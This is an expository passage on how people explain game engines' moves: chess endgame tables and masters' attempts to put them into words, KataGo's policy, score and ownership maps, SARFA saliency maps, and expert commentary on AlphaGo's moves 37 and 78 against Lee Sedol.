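Four of the five phases have a purpose that a player could work towards. The exception is the fourth, for which he gave no method. He called it complex and fluid, wrote that no textbook contained it, and described its "excruciating slowness and mystery". It is the longest phase, and a player who knows the other four will still get stuck there.

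People can win the ending without a full explanation of how to do so. In *Brace of bishops*, Keene recalls winning it in a 17-hour game at a tournament in Alicante in 1975, eight years before Thompson's table. His human opponent could make mistakes, so the win is weak evidence that anyone could then have explained how to beat the best defence.

### Queen against two bishops

Michie and Hayes-Michie then tried a harder ending, king and queen against king and two bishops. Roycroft sent thirteen chess masters and endgame specialists a 71-move win, the longest the ending allows, and asked them to describe its main features. As an example, he enclosed his division of the earlier ending into five phases. Only three replied, and all wanted to stay anonymous. Michie and Hayes-Michie suspected that the complexity had put the others off, though some may have been busy.

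The three replies divided the same 71 moves differently:

| Reply | Stages | What the writer named |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | The drawing position to avoid, and sudden long queen moves |
| Second | Moves 1–5, 6–24, 24–60 and 60–71 | Squeezes, pins, and attacks that change direction |
| Third | Moves 1–10, 11–43 and 44–71 | Freeing the king, squeezing the bishops, driving them to a corner |

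The first writer listed queen moves to distant squares at moves 13, 21, 41, 50 and 63. These moves capture nothing, and their benefit comes somewhere in the next few dozen moves. The only explanation he could give was that they control important squares. After seeing the 71-move line, he still had the usual question about an alternative move: how would White win if Black's king went to c2 on move 33 or 34?

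The second writer gave the most detail, and he fully explained the position that White must prevent, in terms a player can remember and use. Italian analysts had described this position in the 1760s. Black's king and bishops form a fortress near a corner, which holds because of a zugzwang, a position in which the side to move would rather pass. With White's king on h5 and queen on e8, against a black king on g7 and bishops on f5 and f6, White wins if it is Black's move but only draws if it is White's. If all the pieces are one file closer to the centre, there is no zugzwang and White wins.

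He saw no pattern that would help a player choose among the manoeuvres he had named and find them in the right order, and he suspected that there was none. He thought the best players could hardly foresee a tenth of such a win. He also doubted that his own stages were real, writing that in translating for humans "we 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" He was still willing to teach with patterns, "real or imaginary", if they helped a player to win.

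His doubt about the stages seems justified, because the third writer placed them so differently. But all three replies mention a drawing position that White has to prevent, and describe White driving Black's pieces to the edge or into a corner. The masters could explain White's aims, but not why a particular move was the quickest way to achieve them.

### Queen against rook

Jansen's study of king and queen against king and rook quantified this difficulty. Thompson challenged the American grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against Thompson's program Belle, which used a table to defend perfectly. Jansen dates the challenge to 1977. Browne could force a win in 31 moves from the starting position, and he had 50 moves, after which the defender can claim a draw if nobody has captured a piece or moved a pawn.

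In the first game, Browne stopped after 45 moves. Twelve of them were mistakes, meaning moves that left the win further away than the best move would have. Together they added 23 moves to the win, so he would have needed 31 + 23 = 54 in all. After a week of intensive preparation, he tried again from practically the same position, rotated on the board. He again made twelve mistakes, but they added only 19 moves, and he won in 31 + 19 = 50 moves, with none to spare.

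In *Browne v Belle*, the Chess.com blogger DavidMMIX dates the second game to 1978 and attributes the win to a repeating zugzwang over the last 16 moves. A player can describe that pattern and practise it. Jansen thought Browne had been slightly lucky to reach it. The two games were similar up to move 31, and Jansen doubted that Browne had learned much about those moves in his week of preparation. Most of Browne's mistakes came when the win was between 14 and 20 moves away.

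Jansen also examined 24 games between masters and grandmasters that reached this ending. The players with the queen made 245 moves, 79 of them mistakes, and lost an average of 0.72 moves of progress per move. At that rate, they could beat a perfect defender within 50 moves only if they started within about 14 moves of the win. Yet they won all 24 games. The defenders' mistakes were just as serious, which probably explains why players used to think the ending was easy.

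Masters made far fewer mistakes when they were within about eight moves of the win. Between about 7 and 15 moves away, they lost at least as much progress as they made. Further away, they made slow progress again. Jansen's partial explanation is that players can calculate short wins and find most of them in books. Far from the win, many moves are good and simple rules work, such as moving the king away from the edge. In the middle range, calculation takes too long, the rules are less reliable and books offer no positions to learn from.

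Some moves therefore fit neither kind of explanation, because the line is too long to show and no simple plan picks out the right move. The evidence comes from one ending and a few games, so the distances would differ elsewhere.

A win can be hard to find even when a player knows it exists. ChessBase's *A Game That Outlasted the Day (3)* describes a tournament game between Gorkov and Golubenko that was drawn after 228 moves under the rule that ends a game when 75 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. The endgame tables showed a checkmate in 39 moves from the final position.

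### Getting rules out of a table

John Nunn, an English grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, was one of the thirteen masters on Roycroft's list. In the 1990s he wrote three books based on endgame tables: *Secrets of Rook Endings*, *Secrets of Pawnless Endings* and *Secrets of Minor-Piece Endings*. He used the tables to find the results of many individual positions, not only the longest wins, and then looked for the features that changed the result. In rook and pawn against rook, for example, positions can be grouped by the pawn's square, and a player can study one group at a time.

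Nunn paid particular attention to positions in which either side would do worse if it had to move. These positions help someone writing rules because they mark the border between a win and a draw. A player can aim for such a position with the opponent to move, as with the fortress against the queen. The verdicts in the books come from the table, but a person has to decide how to group the positions and what to call them. Players still have to look up the exact moves in positions outside these groups.

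A table can also check a rule that people already follow. Jansen treated a rule, such as "give check", as a way of selecting moves, and measured how often the selected moves did better than a random choice at each distance from the win. A teacher can use this to see where a rule helps and where it misleads, without needing a theory of why.

Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted a program to find the ideas itself. They used CIGOL, a program by Stephen Muggleton that looks for general rules in examples and invents new terms when needed. They began with the very simple task of recognising illegal positions with a white king, a white rook and a black king when it is White's turn. There are 64³ = 262,144 ways to place the three pieces, and about a third are illegal.

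In one session the user entered two illegal positions with the rook on h1, one with the kings on c4 and d5 and the other with the kings on c5 and d6. The program first proposed that every position with the kings on the c and d files and the rook on h1 was illegal, and the user rejected this. It then grouped the row-number pairs (4, 5) and (5, 6) as examples of a new relation and prompted the user to name it, and the user typed "adjacent".

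The program had found a useful relation in raw positions, and a person had recognised it as a named idea. But beginners learn about kings on neighbouring squares early on, and the program had not yet been tried on any of the hard endings. Michie and Hayes-Michie also pointed out that human experts overestimate how many of their own rules they can state, and that they teach apprentices mostly through well-chosen examples. A graded series of positions may therefore be the best explanation available when a plan in words fails.

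### Wins of several hundred moves

The tables for six and seven pieces contain wins far longer than any human plan. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a position with king, rook and knight against king and two knights in which the stronger side needs 243 moves to reach a simpler winning ending. In 2000 Ken Thompson and Peter Karrer found that the longest checkmate in this ending takes 262 moves. The seven-piece tables from Moscow's Lomonosov University contain a checkmate in 549 moves, starting from White's queen and pawn against a rook, a bishop and a knight.

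The 549-move win lacks the usual signs of progress. In simpler endings the stronger side drives the enemy king to the edge, but here Black's king moves to the edges, the corners and back to the centre without visible direction. White's king visits all but 12 of the 64 squares. A player shown the positions after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 moves could not put them in order by how close White is to winning. Black's pieces seem to have more freedom after 400 moves than after 200.

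Only the play after move 508 can be explained in ordinary chess terms, because Black can no longer avoid losing material and the rest is technique. Before that, the table gives a number that falls by one each time White moves, and nobody has found a plan that a player could follow instead.

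## Showing the engine's view as a picture

An endgame table gives one number for a whole position, while the network in a Go engine also gives numbers for each of the 361 points. A review program can draw these numbers on the board as colours. Go players who study with engines mostly look at four displays: a policy map, the candidate moves, a graph of the score lead and an ownership map.

### The policy map

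The policy map shows the policy network's probabilities on the board. KaTrain, a free program for playing and reviewing Go games, displays it at the press of a key. According to the program's description, *Go/Baduk/Weiqi playing and teaching app with a variety of AIs*, the map ranks moves "in the absence of any 'reading'". Go players use "reading" to mean calculating ahead.

The map can suggest what kind of explanation a move needs. If the network gave the engine's final choice a high probability from the position alone, the reason is probably a familiar shape. If the probability was tiny, the search found the move, and the explainer should look for the line that changed the evaluation.

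KataGo's notes on its methods describe the policy's purpose as simply suggesting moves for the search to explore, but players sometimes take the probability it gives a move as a judgement of the move's quality. Two equally good moves can have very different probabilities, because the search tends to favour the move the network already gives a higher probability, and the network is then trained to match the search.

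A network can also give a correct move almost no probability. The notes show three positions in which an older KataGo network gave the correct move 0.008%, 0.03% and 0.11%, all below the 0.28% that an equal split among the 361 points would give. Each of these moves still ranked above almost every other move on the board, but a player could see that only on a map with a logarithmic colour scale, where each step in colour represents the same ratio of probabilities.

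Version 1.15 of KataGo, released in July 2024, added a model trained on human games. It predicts the moves of players of a chosen rank, from 20 kyu (near beginner) to 9 dan (the strongest amateurs), much as Maia does for chess. A coach can put the map of predicted moves for a 5-kyu player next to the engine's own map to find a good comparison move. KataGo's documentation also suggests using the model in game review to focus on the mistakes that a player four ranks higher would be less likely to make.

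### Candidate moves and the score graph

After a search, review programs mark the candidate moves on the board. Lizzie, an interface for Go engines, prints the win rate and visit count on each one. KaTrain colours them by how many points each is expected to lose and draws a small dot where the uncertainty is high. Hovering over a dot shows the main line.

KataGo's documentation includes a sample analysis of a position in which Black started with two extra stones and White is to move:

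| Move | Policy probability | Visits | Win rate | Score lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q5 | 89.3% | 495 | 86.7% | 8.2 |
| D4 | 2.2% | 2 | 93.7% | 12.3 |
| Q16 | 0.7% | 1 | 93.9% | 13.0 |
| D16 | 0.6% | 1 | 93.5% | 12.1 |

The figures here appear to be Black's chances, so Q5, which has the lowest figure, is White's best move. A setting in KataGo determines whose chances it shows, and a reader who takes these for White's would think it had chosen its worst move.

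The visit counts show how much to trust the other rows. With one visit, a win rate is only the network's first estimate for the position after the move. The estimate that D4 loses four points rests on two visits, so the explainer should play D4 on the board, or restrict the search to it, before telling a player who wanted D4 that it is a mistake.

The score graph plots the lead after each move of the game. KataGo originally reported the average final margin of its games against itself. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, players objected to calling this figure points. David Wu, KataGo's creator, offered to train the network on a new target, the adjustment that would make the game even, though this would make training several percent less efficient. KataGo now reports both the expected margin and this adjustment, called the lead. For Q5, the lead is 8.2 points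 and the expected margin is 10.4.

The empty board provides a check on the definition. White gets about seven points for playing second. If Black passes on the first move, White becomes the first player, and Black would need about seven points instead. The pass should therefore lose Black about 14 points, and Wu expected the new target to give 13 to 15.

A sharp step in the graph shows when a player lost points and how many, but not where on the board the loss occurred.

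### How KataGo came to predict owners

AlphaZero's training gets one result from each game, a win or a loss. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu pointed out that this result follows from who owns each point at the end and the winning margin, and he trained his network to predict those as well. Other researchers had tried similar targets in 2018, in a program that learned from human games.

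For each point, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual owner. If Black ends up with the point, the penalty is 0.11 for a prediction of 90% for Black and 2.30 for a prediction of 10%. If the network loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the ownership penalties are largest in that corner, whereas the game result alone doesn't show where the mistake was.

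Wu tested the idea by leaving the ownership and score targets out of a two-day training run. The resulting network was 190 Elo points weaker than the main one after the same amount of self-play. It had needed about 1.65 times as much computation as the main run to reach the same strength.

The pictures shown to players grew out of these training targets. Wu posted early maps under his forum name, lightvector, in *Predicted ownership heatmaps*, and later announced a command that sends the map to other programs during a search. He hoped Lizzie and similar tools would display it.

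The networks behind the maps are still changing. By September 2026 KataGo was training transformers, the type of network that language models use. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a website for reviewing games, reports that it has moved to KataGo's strongest transformer, and claims stronger analysis at the same speed and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. KaTrain 1.20.0 comes with KataGo 1.18.1.

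### Reading one move from the ownership map

KataGo gives each point on the board an ownership value from −1 to +1. If +1 means that a point is certain to be Black's, +0.30 means that Black has roughly a 65% chance of owning it. Under rules that count stones as well as surrounded points, each point adds its ownership value to Black's expected margin.

Suppose that Black has a weak group of six stones around K16, near the top of the board. The engine wants to jump to K12, towards the centre, which surrounds nothing. The player wanted to extend on the right side, near R10, and take territory there at once. The figures below are invented:

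| Point | Points like it | Before the move | After the jump | After the side move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K16, a stone in the weak group | 6 | +0.70 | +0.80 | +0.30 |
| K12, where the jump lands | 1 | +0.56 | +0.80 | −0.40 |
| F11, an empty point in the centre | 12 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| R10, an empty point on the right | 8 | +0.22 | +0.10 | +0.70 |

Compared with the jump, the side move gains 8 × 0.60 = 4.8 points on the right. It gives up 6 × 0.50 = 3.0 points in the weak group, 1.2 at K12 and 12 × 0.40 = 4.8 in the centre, a total of 9.0. The jump is therefore better by 9.0 − 4.8 = 4.2 points. After the side move, White gains the centre, and Black loses the group in about a third of the expected games, compared with only one in ten after the jump.

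Comparing only the maps before and after the jump would show much less. K16 rises from +0.70 to +0.80, because the earlier map already reflects that Black will probably jump. In this example the search spent 80% of its visits on the jump and 20% on the side move, so each figure in the "before" column is the weighted average of the two columns to its right. To see what a move achieves, it is better to compare the map after it with the map after the player's own move. KataGo can report a map for each candidate move.

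The sum of the ownership predictions over the points may differ from the score lead the program displays. Wu explained that the network predicts ownership and score separately and that small errors on single points can add up across the board.

The two maps show where the jump helps and roughly how much, but not why the group becomes safer. Black might gain room for two eyes, the separate internal spaces that make a group impossible to capture, or might connect to friendly stones further down. The maps also don't show how Black should answer an attack from the left or from the right. To show that, the explainer has to play out White's main replies and put the plan into words.

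### An average is not a forecast

An ownership map averages over many possible games and may match none of them. If a fight decides who gets an area, and half the lines end with it at +0.9 and half at −0.9, the map shows 0. It also shows 0 for an area that neither side ever controls. KataGo can report the standard deviation of each point's ownership across the search, which would be 0.9 for the contested area and about 0 for the neutral one.

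Some details of the maps make sense only as averages. When a corner has a single black stone on its 3-4 point (third line from one edge, fourth from the other), lightvector's map shows E17 as probably White's, although White has no stone there, because the network predicts that White will approach the corner at E17 and keep the stone.

A 6-dan player asked how another map could show White as more likely to own C17 than B18, which is closer to the corner. Wu replied that a white stone invading at C17 usually survives, but that Black still gets B18 in some of those lines.

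Players have also mistaken the map for influence, the effect that stones on the board have on the area around them. A German Go magazine used that word for the shaded black and white squares in a 2019 diagram about AI Sensei. Jasiek (2019), in *KataGo does not show influence*, objected that the squares show expected control of each point at the end of the game. KataGo's term for this is predicted ownership. A pupil who reads the shading as influence will look for its cause in the stones on the board, when it may come from a move that nobody has played yet.

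In the same thread, a 3-dan player from Australia described using the maps to correct misjudgements about which groups were weak. For instance, the map might show that stones that looked safe were captured in a quarter of the variations. The player added that this could be a misinterpretation. One player's account is weak evidence that the maps teach anything. A map is also wrong wherever the network misjudges a group, as KataGo has done with groups that form a ring.

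### Saliency maps in chess

Chess squares have no owner at the end of the game, so chess pictures usually mark pieces instead. A saliency map highlights the pieces that most affect the engine's choice of move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA, a method for making these maps. It removes one piece at a time, has the engine score the moves again, and measures how much the chosen move's score drops compared with the others. The kings stay on the board, so a full board needs 30 altered positions. Spinnato's method, which removes pieces in every combination, needs more than 16,000 for 14 pieces.

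In one position Stockfish plays Bb6, trapping Black's queen and rook. White's knight on a4 protects the bishop on b6, so removing the knight spoils this move in particular. Older methods marked White's queen because removing it makes Bb6 worse, but removing it makes every other move worse by about the same amount.

SARFA first turns the scores Q of all the moves into shares:

P = exp(Q of the chosen move) / sum of exp(Q) over all moves

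Δp is the fall in P when a piece is removed. K = 1 / (1 + D), where D measures how much the removal changes the other moves' shares relative to one another. The piece's saliency is 2KΔp / (K + Δp), which is high only if both K and Δp are high.

Here is an invented case with three moves, of which the engine chose A:

| Piece removed | Scores of A, B and C | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
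| None | 2, 1, 1 | | | |
| Knight | 0, 1, 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Queen | 0, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Removing the pawn leaves A as good as before and improves B. Puri and colleagues wanted such a piece to score low, but in this small example K reduces its saliency only from 0.50 to 0.46. The reduction can be larger in real positions, which have more moves. Whether the pawn should be marked at all depends on the player's question, because for someone who wanted to play B, the pawn is the reason not to play it.

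The method cannot mark an empty square, though an open file is often the point of a move. It also misses pieces that do the same job. If two rooks guard a square, removing either one changes little, so the method might not mark either.

Puri and colleagues showed 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with a SARFA map, and were about ten seconds faster with the map. With maps from two older methods they solved only 41% and 25%, so a poor map may be worse than no map. These results need some caution, because the paper's text describes the maps behind the 25% figure as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its own table. The researchers also made the maps from the engine's move, so the highlighted pieces hinted at the solution. They did not test whether the players later did better on puzzles without a map.

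A more general criticism is that one map can fit several explanations. In another example from Puri and colleagues, Stockfish gives up a rook on d4. They explain that White's queen is overloaded, because it has to guard both g2, where Black threatens checkmate, and a rook on a5. Someone looking at the highlighted pieces could decide that the sacrifice is only an attack on g2, or only a way to win the rook on a5. The map does not show which pieces act together or in what order. Matthew Sadler, an English grandmaster who has written about AlphaZero's games, made a similar complaint about engines in The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022). He said they can always bring out the key points of a position, "but never the actual key point itself".

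A map can still rule out some explanations. If removing a piece changes nothing, an explanation that depends on that piece alone is probably wrong. The markings also agree well with human judgement. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA scored a piece they had marked higher than one they had not about 92% of the time. The figure stayed the same when the researchers removed an irrelevant piece from each position. But agreement with experts shows only that the markings are plausible, and they may still misrepresent how the engine chose its move.

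The problem of many stories is worse for pictures of a network's attention, the weights that determine how much each square draws on every other square inside the network. lczerolens' *Visualise Heatmaps* shows how to draw these weights on a chessboard for a Leela network. Its example network has 24 sets of weights per layer, and each set gives one picture for each of the 64 squares, so a single layer yields 1,536 pictures of one position. Someone looking for a picture that supports a favourite explanation has a good chance of finding one. Unlike SARFA's maps, these pictures are made without changing the position, so they do not show whether the engine would have chosen a different move without the highlighted piece.

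## Explaining AlphaGo's moves during and after the 2016 match

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won 4–1. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* reports a worldwide audience of over 200 million. Professional players explained the moves live from the board alone, without the policy maps and candidate lists that review programs now display. DeepMind's team had AlphaGo's figures and released a few during the match and many more that September. The match therefore left a record of both experts' guesses about a stronger player's moves and some of the numbers behind those moves.

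AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 and Lee's move 78 in game 4 drew most of the attention. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, predicted in a tweet that people would discuss both moves for a very long time (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo*, 2016).

### Move 37: a stone on the fifth line

AlphaGo played Black in game 2. Lee had a single white stone on the fourth line from the right edge, in a mostly empty area. AlphaGo left a group of its own stones in the lower half of the board and put its 19th stone on the fifth line, just below and to the left of Lee's stone.

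Go players call this a shoulder hit. The attacker places a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre, and presses it towards the edge. The defender usually pushes along the edge and takes territory, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. Players normally do this to a stone on the third line, where each push secures two points beneath it. On the fourth line each push secures three, and the accepted teaching was that this was too much to give away for influence in the centre.

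Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional, the top rank, gave the English commentary with Chris Garlock, the managing editor of the American Go E-Journal. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post written between the second and third games, Redmond at first took move 37 for a transmission error. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it to where he thought it belonged. He then called the move very surprising, and Garlock said he had thought it was a mistake. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread about the game, a player mentioned reports that one of AlphaGo's moves had made the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals laugh. This was possibly move 37.

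Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply to the shoulder hit. Journalists wrote that he left the room after seeing the move, but the course notes in the University of Alberta's *AlphaGo* list a cigarette break before it. If that order is right, the move did not cause him to leave.

Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and had advised DeepMind since. He also found the move odd at first. After about ten seconds, he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board, and he called it beautiful and "not a human move". He knew AlphaGo's play better than any other professional, but his explanation did not identify a particular stone or threat, so other players had little to check.

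The next day Redmond reviewed the game with Garlock for the American Go E-Journal. He called it exquisite, but he did not credit move 37 with the win. He thought Lee had a pretty good chance until the middle game, when AlphaGo built up an advantage after "a few slack moves" by Lee.

Other professionals disagreed about when White fell behind. In American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016), Lee says he never felt he was leading. Kim Myungwan, a 9-dan professional who commentated on another channel, said around move 150 that Lee had made almost no mistakes. AlphaGo gave itself a high chance of winning from about the middle of the game, when the commentators still could not tell who was ahead.

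### What "one in ten thousand" measured

Redmond also told Garlock that one of the programmers had looked in AlphaGo's files and found that the possibility of playing move 37 was "something like one in ten thousand". DeepMind's website gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". Neither version makes clear whose choice the number describes.

AlphaGo's policy network gave move 37 a probability of about 0.0001, which was its estimate of the chance that a human player would choose the move. The network had learned to predict human moves from about 29 million positions in 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in games that DeepMind had kept out of its training. An exhibit by Google Arts & Culture correctly describes the 0.0001 figure as the chance of "a player selecting that move".

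The one-in-10,000 figure had to be a prediction, because 10,000 people had never faced this position. About 325 points were empty, so splitting the probability equally would have given each point 0.31%, about thirty times more than the network gave this move. The network had in effect learned that people avoid such moves.

The one-in-10,000 figure was not AlphaGo's own chance of winning, as some retellings claim. AlphaGo chose moves for their chance of winning, so it would not have played one that wins once in 10,000 games when it had reasonable alternatives. The value network estimated the result, and the figure did not come from that network. The figure was also not the chance that AlphaGo would play the move, since the final choice depended on the search.

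### How the search overrode the network

AlphaGo's search chose moves by the formula given earlier, using policy probabilities from the human-trained network. DeepMind also had a stronger policy network, which had improved through self-play and won about 80% of its games against the human-trained one, but the human-trained network worked better in the search. According to the University of Alberta notes, this was presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play had pushed the stronger network towards a single best move.

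A low probability delays the search from trying a move but doesn't rule the move out. As long as all moves look equally good, the search divides its visits in proportion to their probabilities, so a move with a probability of one in 10,000 gets its first visit after about 10,000 total visits. If the program assumes that an untried move is two percentage points worse than the others, and the constant c in the formula is 1.5, the first visit comes after about 35,000. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions a second than Deep Blue, but probably still tens of thousands, and it spent about a minute on a move. It therefore had time to examine moves that people would hardly ever play.

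In an invented example, the favourite move has 6,000 of the first 10,000 visits and a value of 0.52. The search then tries the unlikely move for the first time and finds a value of 0.55. Almost every later visit goes to the unlikely move, and if its value holds up, it overtakes the favourite in visits after about 6,000 more. If time runs out after only 3,000 of those, AlphaGo plays the favourite.

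Redmond's description fits this process. He said that move 37 had been on the edge of AlphaGo's search and that the analysis of variations had then promoted it, but added, "I still don't really understand the mechanics of it". He told his listeners how unlikely a person was to play the move, but not the value AlphaGo assigned to it or to the move it would otherwise have played, so they did not learn what the search had found in it.

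In a blog post on AlphaGo's design, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) tried to work out why AlphaGo chose move 37. AlphaGo evaluated each position it reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout, in which a small, fast network chose the moves to the end of the game. Bailey reasoned that move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome its low probability, and that this value must have come from the value network because the fast network had learned from human games.

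Neither step is necessary. In the example above, an advantage of three percentage points was enough. The fast network could also have returned good results, since it only had to play on from the position after move 37, not suggest the move. Bailey's main conclusion is still sound, because the playouts and the training both involved chance, and a search that never reached the move could not have chosen it.

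### Move 78: a wedge that should have failed

Lee played White in game 4. He took territory along the edges, let AlphaGo build a large framework in the centre, and then invaded it. He had been trying this strategy since game 2. Redmond compared it to that of Honinbo Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese master.

Move 78, at L11, was a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones. AlphaGo answered at K10, the centre of the board. Its position collapsed over the following moves, and Lee won after move 180.

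Commentators praised the wedge at once. Redmond called it brilliant in the American Go E-Journal's report of the game, and Gu Li reportedly called it divine. Doubts appeared within hours in the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), where the first reply reported that Kim and another commentator, Haylee, had found no way to make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. Players in the thread argued that the correct answer was L10, the point directly below the wedge. It was not easy to find, and An Younggil, a professional who was watching, said he had not seen it.

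Redmond kept analysing the game through the next day. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that he became convinced the move "didn't actually work".

The praise and the refutation can both be right. If Lee was already losing, every move would fail against the best play, so his best choice was the move whose refutation was hardest to find. Jansen's program defended on the same principle in the queen against rook endgame. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a strong amateur first suggested that the move was a trick, then withdrew the remark. A trick player gives up a better move in the hope of a mistake, but if Lee was already losing, he had no better move.

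### What the DeepMind team could tell Redmond

On the evening after game 4, David Silver, Chris Maddison and Thore Graepel of DeepMind went over it with Redmond, and the conversation continued at breakfast the next morning. Garlock reports that leading members of the team were still trying to understand AlphaGo's mistake.

The program's records provided some facts. Hassabis said that AlphaGo had put the chance of the wedge at less than one in 10,000. During the game he tweeted that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87" (*Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI*, 2016). He later tweeted that the mistake was move 79 and that AlphaGo only realised it around move 87. A chart of thinking times showed that AlphaGo spent its usual minute on move 79 and longer on move 87.

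In game 4, AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high until about move 87, so it could not have shown the team during the game that move 79 was the mistake. Google's statement after the game credited that judgement to the commentators. One of AlphaGo's makers, quoted in *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, had said that "we have no idea what moves it will come up with". In the talks about game 4, the professional may have explained as much to the makers as they explained to him.

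The low probability of move 78 explains only part of what happened. AlphaGo can reuse its earlier analysis when its opponent plays an expected move, and it had probably examined very few lines that began with the wedge. One player in the thread suggested that its search for a reply was therefore much weaker than usual. Another thought a longer search would not have helped, because the estimate did not fall until several moves later. Both players were outsiders and were guessing. Once Lee had played the wedge, its probability no longer mattered, and AlphaGo's reply depended on how it rated K10 and L10. The public statements did not include those ratings.

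A known weakness of this kind of search may be the cause. When a player has only one narrow sequence that works, most sampled playouts miss it, and the average comes out wrong. The University of Alberta notes show a position in the game Hex in which a program gave White a 53% chance of winning after 17,500 simulations, although every white move loses. In November 2016 the Go program Zen estimated its chance of beating the Japanese champion Cho Chikun at 64%. Its playouts had missed his best defence, and it lost a large group and the game. These cases make the explanation of game 4 plausible but do not confirm it.

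AlphaGo's play then got worse. Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, points to moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost AlphaGo points or later opportunities. AlphaGo maximised only its chance of winning, so it gained nothing from solid moves that led to a narrow defeat, and a threat that works only if the opponent overlooks it could have the highest estimated chance.

Commentators could not tell at first whether these moves were blunders or part of a strategy that would pay off later, as AlphaGo's strange moves had in the earlier games. Move 37 and move 87 both looked wrong to experts, but only move 87 was a mistake.

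### Commentary with AlphaGo's own figures

In September 2016 DeepMind published commentaries by Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, another 9-dan professional. Garlock (2016) reports in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* that the commentaries covered the five match games and three games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and included the program's real-time assessments.

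The commentary on game 5 in *Challenge Match* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016) combines AlphaGo's estimates of its chance of winning with human explanations of the moves. AlphaGo played White, and its estimated chance of winning was 56% after move 26, above 70% after move 68, 84% after move 90 and 92% after move 144. Lee resigned at move 280.

| Point in game 5 | What AlphaGo's data showed | What the professionals added |
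|---|---|---|
| The opening, up to move 26 | A 56% chance for White, and moves it preferred for Black | Black's stones are too close together |
| White's jump at move 40 | The choice of move; the commentary gives no estimate | The jump loosely connects White's left and right groups and limits Black at the top |
| White's exchange at moves 58 and 59, which let one of its own groups die | Almost no change in the estimate | The dead stones made White's move 60 work |
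| Black's retreat at move 79 | A line in which Black runs into the centre instead, and 76% for White after its reply | Lee was too confident after his gains on the left |

The reason in the top row comes from Nie Weiping, a senior Chinese professional. He imagined removing four white stones and four matching black stones, which leaves the balance about the same and makes Black's inefficient shape easy to see. Go players call this method tewari. Fan noted that the two positions are not exactly equivalent, since Black gains a little from the exchanges that Nie removed. The argument doesn't draw on AlphaGo's networks, but players can try the same method in other positions.

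The data also corrected guesses about AlphaGo's intentions. Nearly every commentary had predicted how White would answer a certain move by Black in the fight on the left, but AlphaGo's planned line contained a quieter move. Fan cautioned that the program might have chosen differently if Black had really played there.

The figures were less helpful at move 58. White's group died, and Fan wondered whether AlphaGo had blundered again. He checked the data, found that the estimate had hardly moved, and concluded that the program had not been confused as it was in game 4. But in game 4 the estimate had also stayed steady for several moves after the mistake at move 79. A steady estimate shows only that AlphaGo's search had found no problem, and the search could have missed one. Fan himself thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to decide the game at once.

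### What later engines make of the two moves

KataGo is much stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo, and AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would also have played move 37, after making another exchange first. David Wu, KataGo's creator, says that a recent network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. AlphaGo's network gave it 0.01% because it had learned from people, while KataGo's learned from self-play. Move 37 was therefore rare in human play but not hard for a network to find.

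Wu also notes that KataGo's evaluation hardly changes over move 37 and the next few moves. This alone does not count against the move, because an engine's evaluation already assumes the best play, so a perfect move leaves it unchanged. The stronger evidence is that KataGo rates other moves about as highly and does not treat Lee's reply as a mistake. According to a viewer's comment on *AlphaGo to Zero*, a video in which Redmond reviews the game again, Lee's main regret afterwards was a choice between two points in the lower left, far from move 37. DeepMind's website calls the move "pivotal", but the engines' analysis does not support that.

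In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo still gives Black a comfortable lead after the wedge at move 78, in agreement with Redmond's view. This confirmed the doubts some professionals had about the move on the day, four years earlier.

DeepMind's public claims about move 37 have grown since the match. On the day of game 2, Hassabis spoke of surprising and beautiful moves "according to the commentators". DeepMind's website now credits the move with upending "centuries of traditional wisdom". In March 2026, ten years after the match, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that this single creative play had demonstrated the potential of AI and signalled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. Professional players changed their openings after AlphaGo, but none of these statements gives a reason for playing the move in that position.

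### Which parts came from AlphaGo's data

| Explanation | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| People would hardly ever play move 37 | The output of AlphaGo's human-trained network |
| The search promoted move 37 | AlphaGo's files, as Redmond described them |
| Move 37 works together with the other black stones | Fan Hui |
| Move 37 decided the game | Later retellings |
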